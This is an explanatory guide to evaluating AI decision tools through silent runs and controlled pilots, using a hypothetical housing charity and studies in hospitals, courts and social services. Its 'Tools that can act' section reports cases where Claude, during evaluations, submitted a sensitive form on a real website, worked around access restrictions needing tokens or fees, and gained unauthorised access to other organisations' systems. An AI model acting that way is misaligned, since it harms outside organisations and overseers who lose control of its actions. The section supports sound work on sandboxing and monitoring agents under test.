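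Tonekaboni and colleagues planned a six-month silent run to follow the model's performance over time and include some rare events. About 200 patients enter the unit each month, so the trainees could assess up to 1,200. The season also matters, because a charity that runs its test from April to June will receive few requests from families without heating.

A new prompt or model restarts the count. Repairing the connection may also change what the tool receives, so requests from before the repair belong in a separate count.

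### When hidden output points to an emergency

During the silent run, the tool may flag a request as urgent after a caseworker has put it in the ordinary queue. If the warning is correct and the charity keeps it hidden, a family may lose its home. But if someone passes the warning on, the tool has influenced a decision and the run is no longer silent. There are no formal guidelines for this situation, so the charity has to choose a rule before the run starts.

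The argument for running the tool silently is that nobody yet knows whether its warnings are any good. Most may be false alarms, and a false alarm can draw staff away from someone who needs them more. This argument is strong in intensive care but weaker at the charity, where checking a warning takes five minutes.

The charity could open the log each evening, after caseworkers have sorted the day's requests. A weekly check would come too late for a family facing eviction the next morning. A senior caseworker who did not sort the requests would read every one that only the tool flagged, and phone the family if it is urgent. With the middle cut-off from the earlier example, the tool wrongly flags 117 requests a year, so the senior caseworker would read about ten of these a month.

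A colleague's correction doesn't spoil the evidence, because the log holds the caseworker's original decision and the charity scores that one. But the charity should no longer use these families' outcomes as the measure, because the evening phone call may have prevented the eviction that the tool predicted. Caseworkers may also sort less carefully if they know that someone will check their work, so it's worth comparing the share of requests they mark urgent with the share before the run.

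In a hospital, delaying the warning until evening would often defeat its purpose. One option is to make exceptions only for irreversible harm and send those warnings to a clinician outside the treating team, who checks the patient's record and raises a concern only if the record supports it.

### Consent and ethical review

A truly silent run does not affect anyone's case, so the main risk is to privacy. The tool still reads real requests, which at the charity may describe illness, debt or violence at home. If the tool runs on a supplier's computers, the charity needs a legal basis for sending the requests there and a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping or training on them.

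Seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a chest X-ray tool silently as a "service evaluation", which did not require formal ethical approval. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) write in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* that the trusts' own governance teams could approve the project because it did not change existing routines. The researchers anonymised the data before analysing them and registered the project with a regional data oversight group. They considered it unnecessary to involve patients.

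A review would be more clearly necessary if the run interfered with people's cases, for example if the charity phoned families to ask extra questions or a hospital gave patients an additional test to check whether the tool was right. The same applies to the evening check, which is meant to change what happens to some families. Staff who act as reviewers are also taking part in a study. In Toronto, clinicians volunteer after a meeting that explains the model and the aims of the trial.

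Even when a silent run does not require consent, there are good reasons to tell people about it. A kidney clinic in Toronto surveyed families during its silent run and learned that they did not know how the tool would be used in their care. The clinic took this into account when designing the screen.

### The infant kidney study

That clinic's silent run best illustrates what live cases can reveal. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. In many of them it goes away, but others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have painful tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child will need surgery.

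The original data were 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a randomly chosen fifth of these scans, the model had an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on scans from new clinic visits, while the doctors treated the children without seeing its output. On these 523 scans the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery, so its recall was 100% and recall alone would not have revealed the failure.

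The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even though the same software had cropped and adjusted them.

The team examined these causes in turn. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Blanking out age brought it to 0.57, and blanking out side brought it to 0.54. The team then compared the image files. The original images were JPEGs, a compressed format, whereas the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. Nearly all of the loss had come from the file format, which a doctor looking at the scans would have no reason to think about.

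A more careful backtest on the old scans would not have found this fault, even if it had divided them by date, because every image in that collection had the same format.

Because the researchers had now used the 523 scans for tuning, they added them to the original data and retrained the model. A second silent run, on 711 scans from 202 children, gave an AUC of 0.91. Where the researchers had added age and side as inputs, the table shows results for the version of the model that used them.

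| Test | AUC | Recall | Other kidneys wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans, random fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent run, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

The retrained model's AUC recovered fully, but the model wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys that had not needed surgery, compared with 31% in the original test. The team had set the cut-off for 90% recall, but recall on live cases was 97%, so a higher cut-off could probably have removed some false alarms. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct warnings, because a kidney counted as obstructed only if surgeons operated, and a child who had not had surgery by the end of the study may have needed it later.

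Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias and found recall above 90% in each group for which they could calculate it. Some of these figures are based on little data. Recall for girls was 100%, but the second run included only six scans of girls' obstructed kidneys.

### A smaller drop at a children's heart unit

A tool can also do somewhat worse on live cases than on past ones. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model tested at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay for up to three days or for longer. It was right 88% of the time on past cases and 78% of the time in a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions.

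The error rate nearly doubled on live cases, from 12% to 22%, although Rigny and colleagues describe the live results as consistent with the earlier ones. At the earlier rate the model would have made about 126 errors, but it made about 236, a difference much too large to be chance. To look for the cause, the hospital could do as the Toronto team did and rerun the live admissions through the backtest software. If accuracy returned to 88%, the live connection would be at fault. If it stayed at 78%, the patients or the records would probably have changed.

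The drop also weakens the study's claim that its models predict length of stay better than clinicians. The clinicians made their predictions for 50 past cases, and the comparison used a different model from the one in the silent run. The comparison therefore can't show whether the silent-run model did better than the doctors on the ward.

### A homelessness model that held up

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tenants facing eviction normally have to apply for help with their rent, and many who become homeless never do. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes a model that uses county records to identify the 100 tenants at greatest risk, so that the county could contact them first. In tests on past cases, about 20% of the 100 people listed used homelessness services within a year, compared with about 2% of all tenants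 facing eviction.

The researchers had reason to distrust their backtests. Early on, one of the strongest predictors of homelessness was whether the software had filled in a missing age with an estimate. The county's database overwrote old entries, so if a tenant later used a service that recorded ages, their age appeared in the file as though it had always been there. A known age was therefore a clue that the person had later come into contact with social services. The researchers found this leak but couldn't be sure there were no others. A silent run rules out such leaks because the tool makes its predictions before any later information exists.

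In September 2022 the model produced a list of 100 people, and the county went on distributing help as before. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the figure of 20 from the backtests. The existing process had missed 17 of those 22, who had neither applied for rental assistance nor received any.

With only 100 people, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 14% to 31%. A much simpler rule, which ranks tenants by how recently they were last homeless, had found 15 people per 100 in the backtests. The silent run compared the model only with the existing process, so it doesn't show whether the model is better than the simple rule. The county could find out with little effort by drawing up both lists each month and waiting for the outcomes.

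The 17 people also show that a silent run can leave people without help they need. The county had their names a year before anyone could know that the list was accurate. Acting on the list would have meant spending scarce money based on an unproven tool, and 78 of the 100 people on it did not go on to use homelessness services. But phoning people to tell them that help existed would have cost little. An organisation in this position could call a random half of its list, which would help some people at once and show whether the calls work.

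### Counting flags on chest X-rays

The tool in Greater Manchester looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Before using it to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first, a hospital has to choose which abnormalities give an X-ray priority. This involves the same trade-off as choosing a cut-off, because a longer list catches more cancers but also lengthens the priority queue.

Bramley and colleagues estimated the tool's recall on 1,282 past X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. To find out how many X-rays the tool would flag, they ran it silently for two months on all 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. The weekly figures are calculated from their results.

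| Abnormalities chosen | Known cancers flagged | Live X-rays flagged | Flags a week across seven trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 91% | 11% | about 170 |
| 32 | 96% | 22% | about 350 |
| 41 | 97% | 38% | about 610 |

Adding the last nine abnormalities would find 18 more of the 1,282 cancers and produce about 260 more flags a week. The clinicians chose the list of 32. The past cancer cases were an enriched set, so they could not have supported this choice on their own. A backtest on every X-ray from an earlier period could have given similar percentages, but the silent run used current patients and tested the software in the hospitals' own systems.

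The charity can use this design by measuring recall on several years of past urgent requests and counting flags on a month of live requests.

The cancer figures are less certain than the flag counts. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and the researchers assumed that 1% did. They estimate that 99.95% of the X-rays the tool leaves unflagged show no cancer, but on the same assumption a tool that flagged nothing would reach 99%. The set of past cases contains only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal, so the 96% recall doesn't account for cancers the radiologist missed. The paper acknowledges that clinicians used the same images to choose the list and to score it. Two of its eight authors work for the suppliers.

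### Tools that can act

Hiding the output works for a tool that only produces a score, because a score has no effect until someone reads it. An AI agent can send emails, change records and fill in forms, and these actions take effect even if staff can't see them. Suppose the charity tests an agent that writes to landlords to ask for more time. If it sends a real email during the test, a landlord may learn that a tenant has asked for help, and the charity can't undo that.

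A silent run must therefore record the agent's actions without letting them take effect. The charity replaces each function that changes something, such as "send email", with a substitute that records the recipient and the text and then reports success to the agent. The agent also gets a login that can read case files but not edit them. Reading needs limits too, because searching the web for a family's address reveals the address to the search company, and opening a link can confirm an appointment.

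Without such barriers, a test can reach real organisations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

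Telling an agent that it is in a test is also not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The charity should test the barrier before the run by trying to open an outside website and send an email from the agent's account. It should also log all network traffic so that it does not have to rely on the agent's own record.

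A silent run records the agent's actions without carrying them out, so they have no effects for the agent to respond to. If its first step is to email a landlord, no reply arrives, and its later steps are based on a conversation that never took place. The charity can partly avoid this by restarting the agent after each step that a caseworker takes in the real case and recording what it would do next. This gives realistic evidence about single steps, but not about how the agent handles the results of its own mistakes.

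### What hidden output cannot show

Clinicians don't see the tool's output during a silent run, so such a run would not have predicted that the emergency physicians at Duke would ignore their tool. At Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues did show clinicians one kind of output, a set of similar past patients, for 25 cases in intensive care. The clinicians rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on average, and at 4.4 two weeks later, a lukewarm response that accuracy figures would not have revealed.

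The Toronto protocol goes a little further than most. After the trainees see the model's estimate, they judge the patient's risk again, and the researchers measure how far their judgement moves towards the estimate. This tests whether the estimate can change someone's mind, but not how a tired doctor with many other patients would use it, because the trainees have no patients of their own while they take part.

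A silent run shows only part of a tool's effect on workload. Greater Manchester's tool would flag about 350 X-rays a week, but it is not known how much sooner radiologists would read them or how much longer other patients would wait. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that these delays could harm patients with conditions other than cancer.

A silent run also leaves the benefit to the people concerned unknown. In Allegheny County, 12 of the 100 people on the list received rental assistance through the normal process, and four of them (33%) later used homelessness services, compared with 18 (20%) of the 88 who received none. This is more likely because people who apply for help are already in more trouble than because the assistance made things worse, and with only 12 recipients the difference could also be chance. The researchers began planning a randomised trial to test whether the money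 prevents homelessness.

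## Designing a controlled pilot

The controlled pilot is the first stage in which caseworkers see the tool's output, so the result depends on how they use it. Suppose caseworkers working alone leave six of the year's 60 urgent requests in the ordinary queue overnight, and the tool working alone would miss three. Caseworkers will miss three if they always follow the tool and six if they ignore it. If they read as carefully as before and use the flags only as a second check, they will miss a request only when both they and the tool miss it. If their errors are independent of the tool's, this will happen with 10% × 5% = 0.5% of urgent requests, or about one every three years. They could also miss more than six a year if they dismiss correct flags and hurry through unflagged requests.

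### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The cheapest pilot, which gives everyone the tool and compares this year's misses with last year's, can't separate the tool's effect from other changes, such as a milder winter or the departure of an experienced caseworker. Organisations also tend to buy tools after a bad year, which can make the tools look better than they are. If the charity's true miss rate is always 10%, it will occasionally miss ten urgent requests by bad luck but should expect six again the following year, so a useless tool bought after the bad year would seem to have cut misses by 40%.

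A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when it includes many cases. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) compared 40,415 breast exams from before the introduction of an AI system with 40,603 from afterwards. With so many exams, chance is a minor concern, but any other change between the two periods could also have affected the results.

In another version of the design, the same people judge the same cases twice, first without AI and then with it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of AI and other algorithms that advise people, 21 of which used this method. A second look can improve a decision even without AI, so this method can overstate the tool's benefit.

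Many organisations don't have a "before" figure. According to OXD's *Your AI pilot might finally tell you how your service performs* (2026), an essay by a consultancy that works with Canadian governments, few services measure performance at the step where the AI would be used. A comparison group provides that measurement, and the charity can also start measuring this during the silent run.

### Forming the comparison group

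The charity should assign the tool at random, because people who volunteer to use it are likely to be keener or better with computers than their colleagues. The charity can choose which unit to randomise.

| Chance assigns | At the charity | What can spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The output appears for half the requests | Caseworkers carry habits from one half to the other |
| Staff | Five caseworkers have the tool and five don't | Colleagues talk, and the five may differ in skill |
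| Sites | Some offices have the tool | There are too few offices |
| Periods | The tool is on in some weeks and off in others | Habits and unfinished work carry over |
| Starting dates | Caseworkers get the tool one after another | Changes over time look like effects of the tool |

Assigning individual cases to the two groups gives the most units to compare, and differences in skill largely cancel out because every caseworker handles cases in both groups. But this method works poorly for a sorting tool, because moving one request up the queue moves others down. The comparison requests then wait longer than they would have without the tool, which makes the tool look better than it is.

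Caseworkers' habits can also make a pilot understate or overstate the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models people who follow a tool more as they see it more often. Suppose a tenth of all requests are ones that the tool flags but staff would otherwise leave in the ordinary queue. Caseworkers accept 30% of these flags if they hardly ever see the tool and 70% if they see it on every request. If the pilot shows the tool's output on half the requests, they would accept about 50%, so the tool would change 5% of the decisions where it appears. In full use it would change 7%, so the pilot understates its effect. But if caseworkers get tired of flags, they will accept a larger share when they see only half as many, and the pilot will overstate the effect.

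Raji and Liu simulated such habits with data from the Dane County bail study, in which one judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. Changing how often judges saw the score changed its estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes judges have these habits, so it only indicates how large the distortion could be. The original researchers had tested for carry-over between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test varied only the order of cases, so it could not detect a habit that depends on the overall share of cases with a score.

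In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 69% of trials assigned people, 19% assigned individual decisions and 4% assigned groups such as sites. The Kenyan trial assigned clinicians. If the charity assigns caseworkers, one with the tool might tell a colleague without it which phrases it picks up, which would shrink the difference between the groups. With only five caseworkers in each group, one group could also easily be better than the other. The charity can reduce that risk by pairing caseworkers who performed similarly during the silent run and tossing a coin to decide who in each pair gets the tool.

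The tool may also affect work it isn't used for. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, gave an AI system to about half of 647 workers. It measured the effects separately for chats the AI could handle and chats it could not. The charity could check whether caseworkers with the tool become slower at answering the phone.

Assigning whole offices prevents most of the talk between groups, but few charities have enough offices. With four offices, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the tool, so even if both did better than the other two, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that common statistical methods give too many false positives with fewer than about 30 groups. For very small numbers, it recommends analysing group-level results,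 such as one average per office. Small numbers are normal in such trials. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* says the median may be as low as 12 groups.

Alternating weeks suits a small team better, because each caseworker works both with and without the tool. The charity can toss a coin to decide which week in each pair uses the tool, so that the tool weeks don't always include the day rents fall due. It should count each request under the week it arrived and clear the queue before switching. Whatever caseworkers learn from the tool will still carry over into the weeks without it.

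With staggered starting dates, everyone eventually gets the tool, which staff may find fairer. But more people have it in the later months, so if misses fall as winter ends, the tool may appear to be the cause. The charity therefore has to compare people with and without the tool in the same month. It doesn't have to measure everyone every time. *Optimal designs for incomplete stepped wedge trials* (2026) gives the example of a free breakfast scheme in Welsh primary schools. A staggered design that visited a third of the schools twice and the rest once would need 63 schools and 84 visits, compared with 88 schools and 176 visits for a before-and-after comparison with a control group. The figures for both designs depend on a guess about how similar the results of two visits to the same school would be.

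Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering the end dates as well, so that some people lose the tool at randomly chosen times. Comparing long-standing users with new ones shows whether the benefit grows or fades, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether users' own skills have suffered. Only 51 of the 274 trials checked for such changes.

The design needs at least two people for each time step, so ten caseworkers allow at most five steps, with one person on each schedule. In a simulation where people gradually come to over-trust a tool, estimating the overall effect more accurately than by assigning individual decisions took about 175 decision-makers when the over-trust was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak. A team of ten should therefore accept some carry-over. For a tool that sorts a queue, alternating weeks are probably best.

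An organisation that refuses to assign cases at random can compare cases just above the tool's cut-off with cases just below it, which should be nearly alike. Corbin and colleagues suggest this for tools that show a warning only above a certain risk. The comparison measures the tool's effect only on borderline cases, and the charity has few of those.

### How many cases the charity needs

The charity hopes that the tool will halve the share of urgent requests that staff miss, from 10% to 5%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

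n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.842 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The charity gets 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 urgent requests per group. Two groups need more than 860, which is over 14 years of its caseload.

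Detecting a smaller difference takes far more cases, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The mammography study used the same formula and needed 1,787 exams per group to detect a fall from 7.6% to 5.3% in the share of women called back for more tests.

If chance assigns caseworkers instead of requests, the charity needs even more. Decisions by the same person resemble each other, just as reworded versions of one request do, so the same correction applies. The number to divide by is called the design effect:

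design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike two decisions are when the same person makes them than when different people do. With 120 requests per caseworker and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.02 = 3.38, so the year's 1,200 requests are equivalent to about 355 independent ones. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for ρ in training programmes at clinical sites. At 0.10, the 1,200 requests would be equivalent to only about 93 independent ones.

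Researchers make this correction in small AI studies too. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) had 61 community health workers complete four tasks each and treated the 244 results as equivalent to 140 to 190 independent ones.

A longer pilot soon stops helping. As m grows, the information from k people approaches that of k/ρ independent cases, which is 10/0.02 = 500 for the charity. It needs more than 860, so if each caseworker stayed in one group throughout, it could not reach 80% power however long the pilot ran. The charity would need more caseworkers, or to have each one work both with and without the tool. Even then, it would need the 14 years of urgent requests unless it pooled cases with other charities.

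### What a small pilot can measure

The charity can learn more in a short time from outcomes it can record for every request. To compare averages, it needs 15.7 × (s/d)² cases per group, where s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual cases vary) and d is the difference to detect. Suppose reading times have a standard deviation of four minutes and the charity wants to detect a change of one minute. If it assigns individual requests, it needs about 250 per group, which takes five months. If waiting times for a first call on urgent requests have a standard deviation of eight hours, it can detect a fall of six hours with 28 urgent requests per group, which takes just under a year.

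*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of this size, tested a tool for checking applications for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not answered a claim. Across 204 cases, reviewers with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. Each case had several requirements to check, which gave reviewers many chances to make an error. The study also compared results with and without the tool on the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cancelled out.

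Caseworkers may save time by reading less carefully, so the charity should report times alongside the number of missed urgent requests, even though that number is too small for a firm conclusion. People who don't know which group a request belonged to should decide whether it was urgent.

The main comparison should be between everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. Comparing users with non-users would mix the tool's effect with differences between keen and reluctant caseworkers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses the first comparison to analyse a trial of a chatbot for patients.

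Use can also change during a pilot. Nava PBC, a US company that builds public services, describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline, which a pilot of two or three weeks might have missed. The evaluation also included a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. A small organisation can likewise measure accuracy on prepared cases and usage on live ones.

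### Gradual exposure and stopping rules

The charity can limit harm by starting small. In the first month, two caseworkers might use the tool, but only to move requests up the queue. A colleague would continue the evening check from the silent run. If no serious fault appears, three more caseworkers could join.

Gradual exposure can distort the results if the charity pools all the months. Suppose the tool makes no difference. In April, requests wait four hours and ten out of 100 go through the tool. In December, requests wait ten hours and 50 out of 100 go through it. The average wait is nine hours with the tool and 6.1 hours without it, only because a larger share of the tool's requests came in December. Comparing the groups within each month avoids this.

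Before the pilot starts, the charity should write down what would make it stop the pilot. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals name the people responsible, prepare a way to switch back, and define triggers for suspension, such as safety events or repeated overrides. This design is untested, but a charity can fit the same items on one page.

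One irreversible error should pause the pilot the same day, until someone has found the cause. For other misses, the charity can set a limit. Suppose caseworkers using the tool handle 15 urgent requests in six months, and the pilot pauses at the fourth miss. The pilot then has a 6% chance of pausing unnecessarily if the true miss rate is still 10%, and a 70% chance of pausing if the rate has risen to 30%.

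Checking for success needs more care. If the tool makes no difference, but the charity tests for one at regular intervals and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive is higher than 5%.

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Each extra look at the results raises the chance of a false positive. The charity can test once, at the end, or use a stricter threshold at each look. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The limit of four misses can be checked daily without this problem. The number of misses never goes down, so the 6% already covers the whole pilot.

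The charity can make its rules harder to relax by filing them with someone outside the project. Grimon and Mills, for example, entered their trial of an algorithm for child-protection workers in a public registry in advance (*Better Together?*, 2025).

### When the supplier changes the model midway

If the model is replaced in the fourth month, the charity ends up with two short pilots of two different tools. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout a trial, but acknowledge that language models often change. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the researchers had to retrain one of the chatbot's models during the trial.

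The charity should ask for a contract that keeps the model version fixed until the pilot ends and requires notice of any change. It can also run the same 50 old requests through the tool every week, since a sudden shift in the answers would point to an unannounced update. If the model changes, the charity should hide the output again, repeat the backtest and do a short silent run before resuming the pilot.

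It should then analyse the two versions separately, comparing each with the requests staff handled without the tool in the same months. Only the new version's results count towards the gate. The earlier results are still useful for learning about staff, such as whether they open the tool at all.

The charity should, however, keep hours affected by short outages in the results, because staff will face outages in normal use too. The nutrition chatbot, for example, had bugs that made it unusable, typically for an hour or less.

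### Measuring reliance

The override rate, the share of outputs that staff override, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. At the middle cut-off in the earlier example, the tool makes 120 errors on 1,200 requests, of which 117 are needless flags and three are misses. Suppose two teams each override 120 outputs.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 120 | 108 | 12 |
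| Right outputs overridden, of 1,080 | 12 | 108 |
| Errors that remain | 24 | 216 |

Team A removes most of the tool's errors, while Team B would have done better by following every output. The charity therefore has to check at least a sample of both the overrides and the accepted outputs to see whether the team and the tool were right. Always following the tool is a useful benchmark, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also simulated it for clinicians.

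*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises how researchers classify these failures. Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. At the charity, an error of commission usually wastes a few minutes, while an error of omission can lead to a family losing its home.

The charity can see how the tool influences individual decisions by recording what a caseworker decides before and after seeing the output, as the Toronto intensive care protocol does with trainees. The clearest sign of over-reliance is a correct first decision that the caseworker changes to match a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, calls this a negative consultation.

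But asking people to decide first also makes them rely less on the tool, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, so it changes the behaviour being measured. The charity could ask for first decisions on a random tenth of requests and compare the final decisions with those on the rest. If the final decisions in that tenth are clearly better, the charity may want to keep the extra step permanently.

If the tool keeps running in the comparison group with its output hidden, the pilot can measure how much caseworkers rely on it without interrupting anyone. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 58 requests as urgent in the comparison group, and caseworkers mark six of them urgent on their own judgement. In the group where caseworkers can see the output, the tool wrongly flags 59 requests and they mark 24 of them urgent. The difference between 10% and 41% is the tool's influence.

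The screen's design also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If caseworkers can accept a flag with one click but must write a reason to override it, the override rate may be low only because they are busy.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Live cases contain too few emergencies that the tool misses to test whether caseworkers would catch them. If the tool misses 5% of urgent requests and caseworkers see its output on 15 urgent requests, it will miss fewer than one on average. The charity therefore has to insert errors, and it should use old or invented requests, because wrongly marking a live request "not urgent" could cause the harm the pilot is meant to prevent.

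Two trials with doctors in Pakistan used this method. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases in 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

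| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. It doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

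The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians. They used ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations were again flawed. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Their scores were 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Some of that gain may have come from trusting the traffic light rather than thinking harder, and the trial can't separate the two.

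An experiment with 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues showed them mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

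*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that over-reliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among online workers with no stake in the answer. The errors misled the radiologists and physicians even though they were experts at familiar tasks, but they were judging test cases, where a mistake hurt nobody. An organisation can't assume that its staff will resemble either group.

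The charity can test in an afternoon whether a wrong output makes caseworkers miss urgent requests. Each of the ten caseworkers sorts 40 old requests, including four urgent ones. The screen shows a wrong "not urgent" for two of the urgent requests and no output for the other two. The charity varies which two across caseworkers, so that each urgent request appears both ways. This gives 20 readings with a misleading output and 20 without. If misses rise from 20% to 60%, a test of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase, or somewhat less because the readings come from the same few people and requests. The charity should do a trial run of the software first. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students a mix of four sound and four flawed writing suggestions, but a configuration error stopped one group from selecting more than one suggestion at once, and the researchers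 could not analyse which suggestions that group had chosen.

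## What controlled pilots and trials have found

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a decision tool called AI Consult at nearly every stage from a first audit to a randomised trial. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. AI Consult sends the officers' visit notes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general language model, and shows them its comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Physicians rated the advice highly and found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but researchers who followed up the patients found no clear benefit to their health.

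### An audit of 100 cases and a review of 1,469

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Early on, Penda's own quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 answers scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. One case had too little documentation to judge. The team found no harmful advice, but by the zero-error formula the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%.

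A later review of the same version found much more potentially harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of trained physicians read the records of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found such advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, an audit of 99 usable cases would find no harmful answers only about once in 3,000 tries. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. If Penda's team counted as harmful only what the later panel called major, which was 2.5% of visits, an audit of that size would find no harm about 8% of the time.

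It is hard to say which standard was better. Penda's team was judging its own employer's tool. On the later panel, a single physician contributed ten of the 37 major cases, and the researchers found on re-reading that many of the 37 were judgement calls. In most of these, the advice went along with an error already in the clinician's notes. The charity could also get 0% from one reviewer and 8% from another, so its reviewers should practise applying its grades of harm before they start.

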